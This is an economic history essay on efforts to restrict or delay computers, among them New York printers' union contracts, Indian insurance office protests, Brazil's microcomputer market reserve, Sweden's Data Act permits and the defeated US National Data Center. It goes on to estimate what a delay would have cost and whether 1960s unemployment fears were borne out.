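In the early 1960s, printers set nearly every word in a New York newspaper on Linotypes, machines that cast whole lines of type from molten metal. The printers and their foremen belonged to Local 6 of the International Typographical Union. The historian Freeman (2021) writes in *Working-Class New York* that the union had "a virtual veto over automation". Publishers could bring in new equipment only after negotiating with the union.

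The publishers wanted to use punched tape that could run a Linotype without anyone retyping the text. The news agencies already supplied stock-market tables on computer-produced tape. The union also defended an older rule that gave its members the right to reset advertisements that arrived already set in type from an outside shop. The members then melted their version down. *The Long Goodbye* (Sherman, 2012) puts the cost to the publishers at $1.2 million a year.

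On December 8, 1962, Big Six went on strike against four newspapers, and the owners of the city's other dailies locked out their workers. The stoppage lasted 114 days. Computers were only part of the dispute, since the union also wanted higher pay and a common expiration date for all the newspaper unions' contracts. The settlement allowed publishers to install tape equipment but strictly limited its use. Publishers could not lay anyone off because of the tape, and they had to share the savings with the unions.

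A dispute over how to share the savings could be enough to keep a machine out. In 1965 Dorothy Schiff, publisher of the New York Post, installed an IBM computer that could prepare more than 2,000 lines an hour, in theory ten times as many as a Linotype operator. Time's *A Concession to Dolly* reports that when she ordered it into use, Bertram Powers, president of the printers' union Big Six, said his members would not run it until she agreed to give the union half the savings in wages. Schiff shut the paper down and threatened to resign. Powers then allowed a week's trial, and the computer set two of the 72 pages in the next issue. But Schiff and Powers never agreed on terms for the years when the Post lost money, and she got rid of the machine, as Time reported in *Newsmen v. Printers*.

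Powers was asking for half the wages saved, before subtracting the cost of the computer. Suppose a machine saved $200,000 a year in wages and cost $120,000 a year to rent. A publisher who kept all the savings would gain $80,000, but one who gave half to the union would lose $20,000. A demand like this can block a machine that would have lowered a newspaper's costs, even if the union says it only wants a share.

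Later in 1965 the Newspaper Guild, which represented reporters and office staff, struck the New York Times for a veto like the printers'. The strike failed after 25 days. Big Six had more power because the papers could not come out without its printers, and it lost that power once managers could produce a paper without them. In the spring of 1974, printers at the Daily News started a slowdown, and the managers put out the paper themselves. Sherman reports that the paper could print two million copies a day with every printer on strike.

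The union and the two papers then agreed on an eleven-year contract. It gave the publishers an unlimited right to automate and let them shrink the workforce as people left. In return, the publishers guaranteed every regular printer and full-time substitute a job for life. The guarantee covered 1,785 people, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Each also got six months of paid leave, and those who agreed to retire got $2,500. Members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, as Time reported in *New York Goes Modern*.

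The Times had first aimed to computerize its typesetting in 1964, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019). It replaced the last of its 160 Linotypes in July 1978. By then newspaper offices around the country had more than ten thousand computer terminals, according to the journalist Carla Marie Rupp. The Los Angeles Times, which had no unions, had been using computers since the 1960s.

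The union caused only part of this fourteen-year delay, since the Times took four years to convert after the contract allowed it to. Printers at the Washington Post accepted a similar lifetime guarantee in 1974, according to APWU (2003), the postal workers' union. Two cities reached the same bargain in the same year, which suggests that the equipment had only recently become good enough for publishers to pay so much to use it. Big Six probably delayed computers at the New York papers by five to ten years. It may also have slowed some papers elsewhere, because many publishers and unions waited to see what New York would do.

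The delay benefited the printers already in the trade. Those working in 1974 kept their wages until they chose to leave, but hardly anyone could enter the trade after them. *Cold Type* (Hochwald 1988), a study of New York's newspapers, found that computers had eliminated almost all the newspaper jobs the printers' union once controlled. The city's elevator operators had no comparable veto, and their number fell from about 24,000 to 11,000 between 1950 and 1970 as passengers began pushing the buttons. Their union won severance pay and retraining for some of them but couldn't save the jobs.

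The guarantee also protected the printers' pay better than their work. By the time Hochwald visited the Times in July 1978, the printers had taken an eight-week course on the new equipment, taught by people they scornfully called "typists". Soon there were too many printers for the work that remained. One printer told Hochwald that the composing room finally had constant air conditioning, but "it's not for us, it's for the machines." In *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, an interview published by History Matters, Daily News printer Helen Zalph said her colleagues had lost control over their work because of automation.

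The harm that the limits on tape did to the newspapers is harder to judge. Four of the seven dailies that Sherman counts had closed by 1967. The Herald Tribune came back from the strike with 92,000 fewer buyers and an annual payroll more than $1.2 million higher. But the strike, the pay rises and competition from television did most of this damage, and a strike over wages alone might have done the same. The limits on tape raised costs at papers that were already weak, and nobody can say whether cheaper typesetting would have saved any of them.

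### India's insurance offices

In India, trade unions and the government both held computers back, for separate reasons. The unions feared that computers would destroy jobs, so they called for laws against them and blocked some installations. The government worried about having enough foreign currency to pay for imports. It put heavy duties on computers and made buyers guarantee that the machines would earn foreign currency, as the historian Ross Bassett explains in *Foreign Computers in 1960s India*.

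The main conflict was over computers at the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation (LIC). Violent protests broke out when its Mumbai office installed a computer in 1963, according to the news site Scroll.in. In September 1966 the All-India Insurance Employees' Association called a one-day strike for November 25 against the company's computers, and the finance minister had to explain the dispute to the Lok Sabha (1966), the lower house of parliament.

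The government did not give in. The next finance minister, Morarji Desai, told the Lok Sabha (1967) that he saw no reason to reconsider the computer and that LIC should settle the matter with its staff. The company was harsher. In the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1968), a member named Purkayastha complained that LIC had suspended or dismissed many employees and withdrawn recognition from the union that most of them supported. He also read out a claim that an IBM 7094 could do a million hours of desk work in one hour, but the 7094 was a large scientific computer, so the claim was little help in estimating how many clerks an insurance company would need.

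By 1969 protests had become so common that the government appointed a committee under the economist V. M. Dandekar. Its members included the trade unionist G. Ramanujam and the industrialist Naval Tata, according to a catalog record for its *Report of the Committee on Automation* (1972). Scroll.in reports that the committee expected no major effect on jobs. But very few Indian organizations had computers then, and most of those used them only for calculations, so the finding was weak evidence about what would happen if every insurance office had one. It also didn't settle the dispute. In August 1972 the finance minister was still assuring members of parliament that the committee had not recommended a powerful computer for Ahmedabad (Lok Sabha, *Installation of powerful Computer System at Ahmedabad*, 1972).

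LIC sent a second computer to Calcutta, its second-largest office, but never got to use it. Mathur, who worked for LIC, recalled in Business Standard's *LIC* that the state's Communist government would not allow it. He said computerization sped up only in the 1980s, so LIC had bought its first computer about twenty years before computers changed the way it worked.

People's Democracy, the newspaper of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), says that the resistance at LIC ended in talks, and that the company brought in its later computers after the employees' association won protection for the staff. The party had reason to present the result as a victory for workers, but the account fits the fact that LIC did eventually computerize, and later had more than 2,000 fully computerized branches.

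It is hard to say how much of the twenty years the unions caused. Import duties would have made computers expensive even without union opposition, and low wages gave employers less reason to replace people. The restrictions didn't prevent India from building a large information technology industry. Bassett traces that industry, which came to employ nearly three million people, to the same decade when the unions were blocking computers. Much of it sells services abroad, and a rule that computer buyers had to earn foreign currency may have pushed some of them to do so.

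### Brazil's reserved market

Brazil restricted computers more strictly than any other country considered here, but it did so to build more of its own. In 1977 the military government began protecting Brazilian manufacturers of small computers from foreign competition. IBM and Burroughs could still make mainframes in the country, but foreign companies could not sell microcomputers there. A government agency, the Special Secretariat for Informatics, enforced the rules and over time extended them to other equipment and to parts.

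Brazilian companies responded by copying American designs, especially Apple computers and the IBM PC. Legal sales grew from about 600 microcomputers in 1980 to roughly 180,000 in 1986. The rules clearly did not keep Brazilians from using computers, so the prices they paid are a better measure of the rules' effect.

Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, compared Brazilian and American computer prices, using price lists for 513 models that a São Paulo newspaper published between October 1984 and July 1992. Comparing average prices would have been misleading, because computers improved every year and the Brazilian and American models differed. The economists therefore used a hedonic model, which estimates how much each feature adds to the price. The features included memory, disk capacity, processor type and whether the computer came with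 a monitor. This let them estimate what a computer with the same features as a typical Brazilian one would have cost in the United States.

They concluded that similar computers cost 70 to 100 percent more in Brazil. That range fits their figures for 1984, which imply a premium of 87 percent, better than those for later years. By 1988 the implied premium was only 27 percent. Brazil's exchange rate explains part of the change, because the government sometimes froze it while prices kept rising, which distorts any comparison in dollars.

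The lag in years was more persistent. In 1985 Brazilian buyers got about as much computer for their money as American buyers got in mid-1981. By 1990 they were more than five years behind. Brazilian computers improved quickly, but American ones did too, and the companies that copied the American computers did not catch up.

Part of the problem was that the government also protected parts makers. Computer companies had to buy components such as transistors and picture tubes from Brazilian suppliers, who charged two to five times international prices. The restrictions also affected exporters in other industries, such as car makers, who needed computer-controlled machine tools. By the end of the 1980s, many people saw the rules as a costly obstacle to these exporters.

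Luzio and Greenstein also estimated what buyers lost by paying more and buying fewer computers than they would have at international prices. Their working paper put the loss at about a third of what Brazilians spent on domestic microcomputers, but they lowered this to nearly 20 percent in the published version (Luzio and Greenstein 1995). The country as a whole lost less, since some of the extra money became profit for Brazilian manufacturers. But the estimate leaves out the work people could have done with better computers, which could easily be the larger loss.

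Small buyers often evaded the rules. The agency could raid large companies and government offices, so they bought legal machines. Individuals bought smuggled ones, which were often better, and took them to illegal shops for repair. One newspaper estimated that smugglers supplied 65 percent of the market for personal computers in 1991. By then the government had promised to open the market and enforcement had weakened, so the share was probably lower for most of the 1980s.

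Fernando Collor became president in 1990 after promising to end the policy by the end of 1992. Customers put off buying Brazilian computers because they expected better ones soon. Manufacturers cut their prices and dropped their least efficient models. The dollar price of a computer of a given quality had been falling by about 17 percent a year and now fell by about 48 percent. When prices are adjusted for Brazilian inflation instead, the annual decline increased less, from 24 to 32 percent. Many engineers lost their jobs, and many of those who stayed ended up selling computers for joint ventures with foreign companies.

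Other scholars judge the policy more favorably. Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, counts it as a success that Brazil developed its own technical ability and limited the influence of foreign companies for more than a decade. Langer, in *Generations of Scientists and Engineers*, describes Brazil as one of the world's major manufacturers of microcomputers, which few people expected of a developing country. Both claims are compatible with the economists' results, because Brazil's industry could build computers but could not compete once customers had a choice.

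### Sweden's permits for personal files

Sweden restricted the storage of personal data on computers rather than the computers themselves. From July 1973, a law required every person, company or public authority that wanted to keep such data on a computer to apply for permission from a new agency, the Data Inspection Board. It was the first national law of its kind. Storing a list of customers required permission, but buying a computer or running a weather forecast on it did not.

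Swedes were used to open public records and trusted their growing welfare state, according to the legal scholars Reichel and Chamberlain. Every resident also had a personal identity number, under a system begun in 1947. The same number appeared on a person's tax and medical records, which made it unusually easy to combine files. By the early 1970s the government and companies had stored a great deal of personal data on computers, and many people thought the rules written for paper records were no longer enough.

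The law's weakness was its definition of a file. *The Data Act 1973* (1973), a translation by Sweden's Data Inspection Board that includes amendments up to 1989, defines a personal file as "any file, list or other notes" that are kept by automatic data processing and contain information about an identifiable individual. In 1973 this meant large registers, because only large organizations had computers. The law did not cover a club secretary who kept the same information on index cards.

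Once people used computers to write letters, keep address books and publish web pages, nearly all of them kept "notes" about somebody. Jacob Palme argued in *Critical Review of the Swedish Data Act* (1998) that almost the whole Swedish part of the internet would be illegal if officials fully applied the Act. He thought it conflicted with freedom of speech. He also warned that inconsistent enforcement invites corruption, because officials can choose whom to punish. He wanted the law to cover only real databases about people.

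That October a new Personal Data Act began to replace the old one, with a transition period for some existing files. The permit system had lasted twenty-five years, longer than the printers' veto or Brazil's reserved market. It was never meant to slow Swedish computing, and there is little sign that it did. It is uncertain whether the system prevented many abuses, because when officials refused a permit, there was no harmful file to count. But it did constrain banks and ministries, which had to explain their plans to an outsider before they could combine registers.

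Falling computer prices undermined the Swedish permits much as they would have undermined an American license for machines above a fixed power. The Swedish law regulated personal information, which was a better target than computing power, but it still covered only information handled by computer.

### The National Data Center

In the United States, opponents stopped a computerized national data center before it was built. Social scientists had proposed it in 1965 to store the data of federal statistical agencies and make them available to researchers. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus 2013) explains that the social scientists wanted microdata, meaning records of individual people, households or firms, instead of published totals. Computers had made it affordable to analyze many such records, and the government's new social programs needed the research.

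*Time* called the plan a "computerized fact vampire" that would collect data from about twenty government bureaus, including the tax and social security agencies. Cornelius Gallagher, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, led the opposition. Congress held four hearings on computers and privacy in 1966 and 1967, according to Flow's *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022), and the speakers mostly saw the government as the threat.

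Gallagher accepted that the researchers meant no harm. *Fifty years of privacy fear*, published by DatacenterDynamics, quotes his worry about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". Officials would face pressure to add more information about individuals, and a statistical collection could become a set of personal dossiers. Members of Congress also feared errors in the records and unauthorized access. Gallagher's argument is one of the better ones from the period for acting early, because it assumes only that officials will find new uses for data they already have and doesn't require anyone to predict a new technology.

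By May 1968 five official reports in two years had favored the center, according to the newspaper article *Americans on File*, and a joint congressional subcommittee wanted work to start at once. Supporters said it would end duplication in federal files and save people from filling out the same forms repeatedly. But public hostility had stalled the project, and the government never built the center.

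The opponents won, and few people other than researchers and taxpayers lost much by it. But the opponents did not get everything they wanted. The agencies kept their existing computer files, and the defeat did not stop them from exchanging records with each other. History News Network notes that fears about centralized federal data continued. It also reports the historian Sarah Igo's view that the center attracted an existing unease about computers, which would explain why the unease outlived the proposal.

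Private companies kept files too. Bassney and Clemens (2023), in *When the State Chooses Not to See*, argue that the lack of a federal center left a gap that companies filled by expanding their existing ability to monitor people. They are right that stopping the center didn't stop the gathering of personal data. Their claim that its absence helped the companies is less convincing. Lenders want to know whether a particular customer pays bills on time, and a statistical center would not have been allowed to tell them. Private credit files would probably have grown just as fast with a federal center.

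The defeat prevented any single federal office from holding everyone's tax, census and social security records on one system, so an official who wanted a complete dossier had to get it from several agencies. That was a useful obstacle, but people who feared surveillance in general were still under surveillance from other sources.

### Limiting a use and limiting the machine

The table compares the five cases. Its estimates of delay are rough, especially for India, where import duties and union resistance overlapped.

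| Case | Restriction and who enforced it | Effect on computers | Jobs and costs | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York newspapers, 1963–1974 | Contract limits on typesetting; the printers' union | Perhaps 5 to 10 years' delay at the city's papers | 1,785 people had jobs for life, but few could enter the trade | Publishers bought the right to automate |
| India, 1960s–1980s | Protests and refusals by unions; government duties and export conditions | Up to 20 years between LIC's first computer and wide use | Staff won protection; nobody has a good figure for the cost | Negotiation |
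| Brazil, 1977–1992 | Ban on foreign microcomputers; a government agency | Computers spread, but 3 to 5 years behind | Buyers lost about a fifth of what they spent | A new president opened the market |
| Sweden, 1973–1998 | Permits for personal files; the Data Inspection Board | Little apparent delay | Paperwork for everyone who kept a file | The definition came to cover almost everybody |
| US National Data Center, 1965–1968 | Political opposition; Congress | One system never built | Researchers lost easy access to data | The proposal died, and other files grew |

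Brazil restricted computers themselves, and its rules were the most expensive. A car maker that wanted a better computer to run its machine tools had no part in the government's quarrel with IBM, but it still paid the higher prices. A limit on one use spares buyers who want computers for other purposes. New York's printers never tried to stop newspapers from computerizing their payrolls, and the American opponents of the data center did not object to a bank's computer.

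The restrictions also differed in how easy they were to enforce. Brazilian officials had to find illegal computers after buyers had taken them home, and they mostly failed. Big Six did not need inspectors, because its members were in the composing room every night and would notice any new machine. Congress only had to withhold the public money that the data center needed. A restriction on a use is easy to enforce when the use happens in a few known places and somebody there wants the rule to hold. Sweden had neither advantage once ordinary people kept files at home.

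People could get around limits on a particular use of computers without breaking the rules. The printers' contract in New York did not stop readers from watching television news or publishers in other cities from automating. Blocking a central data center did not stop credit companies and separate government agencies from keeping their own files. People usually wanted the result more than the particular machine or office that produced it, and a narrow rule left them other ways to get it.

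Limiting one use of a technology is a poor way to slow the technology itself. American newspapers bought thousands of terminals while New York's papers waited, and Swedish permits did not stop engineers from improving computers. People who only wanted to prevent a particular harm could therefore do so without holding back computers, as long as they described the harm accurately. Sweden's law would have required fewer permits, and might have lasted longer, if it had restricted the combining of sensitive registers but not ordinary lists of names.

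## What a delay would have cost

Brazil's computer buyers lost about a fifth of what they spent, but they could still buy a computer. If the United States had delayed computers for everyone, its banks, insurers and laboratories would have had to do the work some other way or leave it undone. The loss would have depended on how good the alternatives were, and it would have been far greater in 1975 than in 1956.

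### Tabulators and canals

Economic historians often value a technology by its social savings, the extra amount society would have spent in a year to do the same work without it. They subtract the cost of doing one unit of work the new way from the cost of doing it the old way, then multiply the difference by the number of units done with the new technology. Suppose a company spends 10 cents to prepare a paycheck by computer, and would have spent 25 cents using clerks with tabulators. If it prepares a million paychecks a year, the social saving is $150,000.

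Robert Fogel invented the method in the early 1960s to study American railroads. He asked what it would have cost in 1890 to ship the same goods between the same places without trains. *Social savings* (Leunig 2010) reviews the results. If wagons had been the only alternative, railroads would have been worth more than a third of national income. But canals were much cheaper than wagons, and once Fogel allowed for them, rail freight was worth at most 4.7 percent of the country's output. Another historian, Albert Fishlow, got about twice that.

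Fogel pointed out that a railroad only slightly cheaper than a canal would still have taken all the canal's traffic, while hardly benefiting the country. Without computers, offices would have used tabulators, and the tens of thousands of computers in use by 1970 similarly show that computers were better, but not how much better. The saving also depends on wages, which were lower in India, so delay cost Indian insurers less than it would have cost American ones.

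The main weakness of the method is that people would have adapted in ways nobody can observe. Without railroads, farmers would not have grown wheat on land far from any water. People would also have dug more canals, and Fogel planned 5,000 miles of them, including their gradients. A historian of computing would have a harder job. If IBM had been unable to sell computers, it would surely have kept improving its tabulators, but nobody knows what a 1965 tabulator would have looked like. Banks might have charged more for checks, and customers might have written fewer.

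The basic calculation of social saving assumes that people would have bought just as much at the old price. This assumption is a much bigger problem for computers than for railroads because computer prices fell so far. Economists prefer to measure consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. Leunig compares the two measures for a product on which people spend the same total amount whatever its price. Consumer surplus is 69 percent of the social saving when the price halves, but only 26 percent when the price falls to a tenth of its original level.

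In Nordhaus's price series, the cost of calculation fell about 70-fold between 1955 and 1965. When the price falls from r to 1, the ratio of the two measures is ln(r)/(r − 1), here 4.25/69, or about 6 percent. A social savings estimate for 1965 based on 1955 prices would therefore exaggerate the benefit about sixteenfold. Nobody would have paid 1955 prices for most of the calculations computers did in 1965. In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), Fogel himself agreed that historians should start estimating how demand responds to price.

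### What computers were worth to banks and insurers

Bresnahan (1986), in *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance*, estimated the value of mainframe computers in banking, finance and insurance, which bought a lot of them. The study inferred this value from how demand for computers responded to price, because economists have no good measure of how much a bank produces and so could not directly check whether its output rose.

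Suppose a bank buys one unit of computing when the price is $100, a second when it falls to $60, and a third when it falls to $20. The three units must be worth at least $180 to the bank. At the final price, all three cost $60, so the bank gains at least $120. Adding up these gains for all buyers gives the area between the demand curve and the price. If banks compete, they have to pass their gains on to customers, so the demand for computers also reflects what the computers are worth to the public.

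The study found a very large gain that computer manufacturers did not capture. *Information Technology, Productivity, and Trade Implications* (Wildman 1992) reports estimated benefits of five times what the financial firms spent. At that ratio, a delay that stopped banks from spending $1 million on computers would have cost the public $5 million in benefits and freed $1 million for other purposes, a net loss of $4 million.

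This method accounts for adaptation better than social savings do, because its evidence includes the choices buyers made, such as a bank buying fewer computers and keeping its clerks when it thought computers too expensive. It still can't account for new tabulators that might have been invented if computers had been delayed.

Wildman doubts that the assumption about competition holds in general. A customer database costs about as much to set up for a thousand customers as for a million, which favors big firms, and big firms may not pass on all their savings. But firms also copy one another's systems, and when they benefit from ideas they didn't pay for, the estimate is too low. Either way, the fivefold figure can't be applied to the whole economy, because banks and insurers, which do little except keep records, probably gained more from each dollar of computing than a steel mill did.

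The result also shows that a delay would have cost bank customers more than IBM. Jaffe (1996), in a report for a federal technology program, explains that companies can rarely charge the full value of an improvement, because competition pushes prices down and rivals learn from each new product. If Congress had asked IBM what a delay would cost, the company would have described its lost rentals, and few bank customers would have known about their own losses.

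### Computers and the productivity statistics

The country's productivity grew more slowly as computers spread, though it should have grown faster if they were so valuable. In *We'd Better Watch Out*, a July 1987 review in the New York Times Book Review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The book he was reviewing described a revolution in programmable factory machines. Solow pointed out that productivity growth had slowed everywhere during this supposed revolution, even in Japan.

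Baily and Gordon (1988) report in *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power* that American business output per hour of work, excluding farming, grew by 2.45 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 0.84 percent from 1973 to 1987. The faster growth came before most offices had a computer. Someone who took these figures at face value might conclude that a delay would have cost nothing.

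That conclusion doesn't follow, mainly because computers were still a small part of the economy. Brynjolfsson (1991) worked through the arithmetic in *The Productivity of Information Technology*. The country's stock of information technology was worth about 10 percent of a year's output. If it earned a return of 20 percent, which is better than most investments, it added 2 percent to output. But the stock took about thirty years to build, so it added less than 0.07 percentage points to growth in an average year. Oil prices, recessions and many other things affected growth far more.

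The statistics were also a poor measure of what computers did in offices. Brynjolfsson notes that the government assumed the output of some banking services was a fixed multiple of the labor that went into them, so a computer that let ten clerks do the work of twenty would appear to have halved the bank's output and left its productivity unchanged. Baily and Gordon attribute no more than a third of the slowdown to bad measurement. Something else must have caused most of it, and productivity might have grown even more slowly without computers.

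So both findings can be true. Bresnahan found a high return on each dollar that one industry spent, while Solow was describing the whole economy, of which that spending was a small part. Some banks may also have used computers to win customers from rivals, in which case the country gained less than those banks did.

American productivity growth recovered in the mid-1990s and stayed strong into the 2000s, according to Reed College's *Case of the Day*. Economists studied the recovery with growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among labor, different kinds of equipment and an unexplained remainder. They credited much of the recovery, which began more than forty years after the first UNIVAC, to making and using computers.

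*Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) attributes the wait to the inventing that users have to do before a computer is worth much to them, which can take longer than improving the machine. An insurance company, for example, must work out which forms it no longer needs and who should do what once the files are on tape. *Beyond computation* suggests that the total capital associated with computers, including intangible assets of this kind, may be at least five times what standard accounts show. Slow delivery of machines does not explain the wait, since *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?*, a study of mainframes from 1968 to 1983, found that the average computer in use was never more than six or seven years behind the best.

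The form of a restriction therefore matters a great deal. A complete ban from 1955 to 1960 would have stopped companies from learning to use computers and might have delayed the gains of the 1990s by five years. A cap that let a few hundred offices keep experimenting would have blocked nearly as many machines but preserved much of the learning.

### The arithmetic of a delay

Suppose the benefits of computers grow by a fraction g each year, and a restriction holds them still for D years before growth resumes at the same rate. From then on the country is always D years behind. Each year it gets the benefits it would otherwise have had D years earlier, so it loses this share of them:

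1 − (1 + g)^(−D)

If growth is 20 percent a year and the delay is five years, the annual loss is 1 − 1/2.49, or about 60 percent. It stays at 60 percent for as long as that growth lasts, even long after the restriction ends. With a one-year delay at the same growth rate, the annual loss is 17 percent. If growth is only 5 percent, a five-year delay causes an annual loss of 22 percent. If growth stops altogether, the delayed country catches up within five years and loses nothing after that.

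The next table applies this to a freeze at the 1955 level until 1960. It assumes that computers brought benefits of $100 million in 1955, and without the freeze these would have grown by 20 percent a year until 1975 and 5 percent a year afterwards. The starting figure is invented, so only the pattern matters.

| Year | Benefits without the freeze | Benefits with it | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
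| 1956 | $120 million | $100 million | $20 million | 17% |
| 1960 | $249 million | $100 million | $149 million | 60% |
| 1965 | $619 million | $249 million | $370 million | 60% |
| 1975 | $3,834 million | $1,541 million | $2,293 million | 60% |
| 1980 | $4,893 million | $3,834 million | $1,059 million | 22% |

In the first year the freeze costs $20 million, which might have seemed a reasonable price for time to retrain clerks. By 1975 it costs more than a hundred times as much, but officials in 1955 would have seen only the early losses. The same could have happened with steam. Leunig cites an estimate that steam engines were worth only about 0.2 percent of British output in 1800, decades after James Watt improved them. A government judging by that figure would have expected a delay to cost almost nothing.

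Pacing sacrifices fewer benefits than a freeze at first, but the loss keeps growing. If a rule had slowed the growth of benefits from 20 to 15 percent a year, benefits would have been 35 percent lower in the tenth year than without the rule and 57 percent lower in the twentieth, nearly as large a loss as after the five-year freeze.

The value of g is uncertain. Benefits can grow faster than prices fall if new users join, or more slowly if the second million calculations are less useful than the first. *How Much Better is Bigger, Faster & Cheaper?* estimates that what mainframe buyers had to pay for a given level of satisfaction fell by 10 to 15 percent a year in the 1980s, somewhat more slowly than the price of raw calculation. If benefits grew at about that rate, a five-year delay would have reduced them by 38 to 50 percent.

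Brynjolfsson's figures allow a rough estimate for the whole economy. If computers added 2 percent to output around 1990 and their contribution had grown by 20 percent a year, a five-year delay would have cost 60 percent of that contribution, or 1.2 percent of output. If the contribution had instead grown by equal steps over thirty years, the delay would have cost a sixth of it, or 0.3 percent of output. At the growth rate of 1973 to 1987, US productivity would have made up the difference in five to seventeen months. The loss would have been a large amount of money every year, but it would not have made the United States poor. The loss would have been larger if the return on computers was well above 20 percent, as the results for banks suggest.

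These estimates are too high for two reasons. Companies would have put the money they did not spend on computers into something else, such as trucks or machine tools, and earned a return on that. The formula also assumes that computer makers never make up any of the lost time. But telephone and radio companies would have kept improving the transistor during a freeze, and computer makers could have started again with better parts.

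### Benefits without a price

Much of what computers did never appeared in sales figures. A government weather service gives its forecasts away, so a better forecast adds little to measured output even if it keeps a fishing boat in harbor before a storm. Price indexes also miss the value of doing things that no earlier machine could do. Greenstein (1996), in *From Superminis to Supercomputers*, argues that this was much of the value of computers between 1968 and 1981. One large computer may be worth more to its owner than two of half the size. For example, a weather forecast for tomorrow is useless if the calculation takes two days.

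Greenstein notes that scientists and engineers were the first to take advantage of faster machines and larger memories. Medicine gained partly through their research, because working out the structure of a large biological molecule can take a huge number of calculations. Delaying these users might have done harm that an estimate based on bank spending would not include.

But the government could have exempted many of them. Forecasting would have been the easiest to exempt, because one public agency did most of it on a few large machines. Universities would have been nearly as easy, because there were few of them, the government already paid for much of their computing, and their computers threatened few clerks' jobs. An inspector would only have had to check that a physics department did not rent out its machine at night for payroll. Medical research could have had the same exemption, but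 hospitals would have been harder, because a computer that keeps patients' records can also send out their bills.

Other benefits that had no price came from the machines a restriction would have targeted. Cash machines let people withdraw money at midnight, and office computers spared typists from retyping whole pages to correct one mistake. An exemption could have preserved these benefits only by allowing computers into ordinary offices.

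A delay would have hurt even exempt users once military contracts no longer covered most of the cost of developing computers. Forecasters, for example, would still have had a license to buy the fastest computer available, but without commercial customers to pay for development, that computer would have been slower and more expensive.

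## What a delay could have gained

A delay can be worthwhile if it lets people avoid or reduce a serious harm. Critics of early computers feared mass unemployment most, and it never came. Computers did help produce false warnings of nuclear attack and made it easier to combine files on private citizens, but hardly anyone could have studied those problems in 1955.

### Unemployment and the 1966 commission

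When Norbert Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther in 1949, he guessed that automation would make unemployment critical in ten to twenty years, which meant between 1959 and 1969. The annual averages below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?*

| Year | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
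| Unemployment (%) | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

At first Wiener seemed to be right, but unemployment fell to 3.5 percent by 1969, its lowest level since 1953, while the number of computers increased several times over. In February 1961, Time's *The Automation Jobless* had reported that labor experts expected the "hard core of permanently unemployed" to keep growing. The monthly unemployment rate reached 7.1 percent that May, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist.

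In August 1964, Congress had set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to study the question. Its fourteen members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers. The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966.

The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work," and blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand. When workers produce more per hour and more people want jobs, the country has to sell more goods and services just to keep unemployment steady. Output grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1960. According to the commission, annual growth 0.4 percentage points higher would have kept unemployment from rising.

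Productivity growth had sped up, as Ben Seligman and other critics said. Output per hour in the private economy grew by about 2 percent a year in the decades before 1945 and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. But much of the increase came from farming. Outside farming, growth rose only from 2 to 2.5 percent.

The fall in unemployment after the 1964 tax cut supported the commission's explanation, because people with the least education gained most. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among people with eight years of schooling or less, and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. Seligman had written in Commentary that using measures like the tax cut against hard-core unemployment was "like trying to light a match to Antarctica". If he had been right, extra spending would have done little for the least educated, because machines had supposedly taken the only jobs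 they could do. Military spending on Vietnam contributed to the later fall in unemployment, but it too worked by raising demand.

Readers had some reason to distrust the commission. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that the government had appointed it "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and pointed out that only two members were economists. But Reuther, who in 1955 had warned Congress of a "catastrophic depression", signed its report. He and four other members complained that it lacked urgency but accepted its analysis.

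The commission also considered restraint. It acknowledged that slower productivity growth might raise employment in the short run, but called the idea "utterly self-defeating" because it would hurt wages and living standards. It recommended that the government keep demand high, hire people who could not find other work, and guarantee a minimum income to those who could not work at all.

### Who lost their jobs

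A low unemployment rate can hide a lot of hardship. Between 1947 and 1964 the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million, and many of those who left, the commission wrote, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". Coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs in seven years. Black workers suffered most, because many had worked on farms and employers in the cities discriminated against them. In 1964 unemployment among nonwhite workers was 9.8 percent, about twice the rate for whites.

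Computers caused very little of this job loss. Mechanical cotton pickers, harvesters and chemicals displaced the farm workers, and halting computers would have left all of those in use. Seligman cited a government estimate that new technology had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. But even in 1960 the country had only four or five thousand computers, most of them in offices. To eliminate a million factory jobs, each would have had to replace at least 200 workers.

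Office workers had more reason to fear computers, but the number of office jobs was growing. The commission listed office machine operators among the winners from technological change. Government statisticians expected clerical jobs to increase from 10.7 million in 1964 to 14.6 million in 1975. The clearest losers from computers came later, in trades such as newspaper typesetting.

Conversable Economist calls the fears of the 1960s "unfounded". That is fair for total unemployment but too strong for individual workers. The commission had no good measure of the distress job loss caused, but it thought that even in good times a displaced worker would probably lose seniority and have to accept lower pay.

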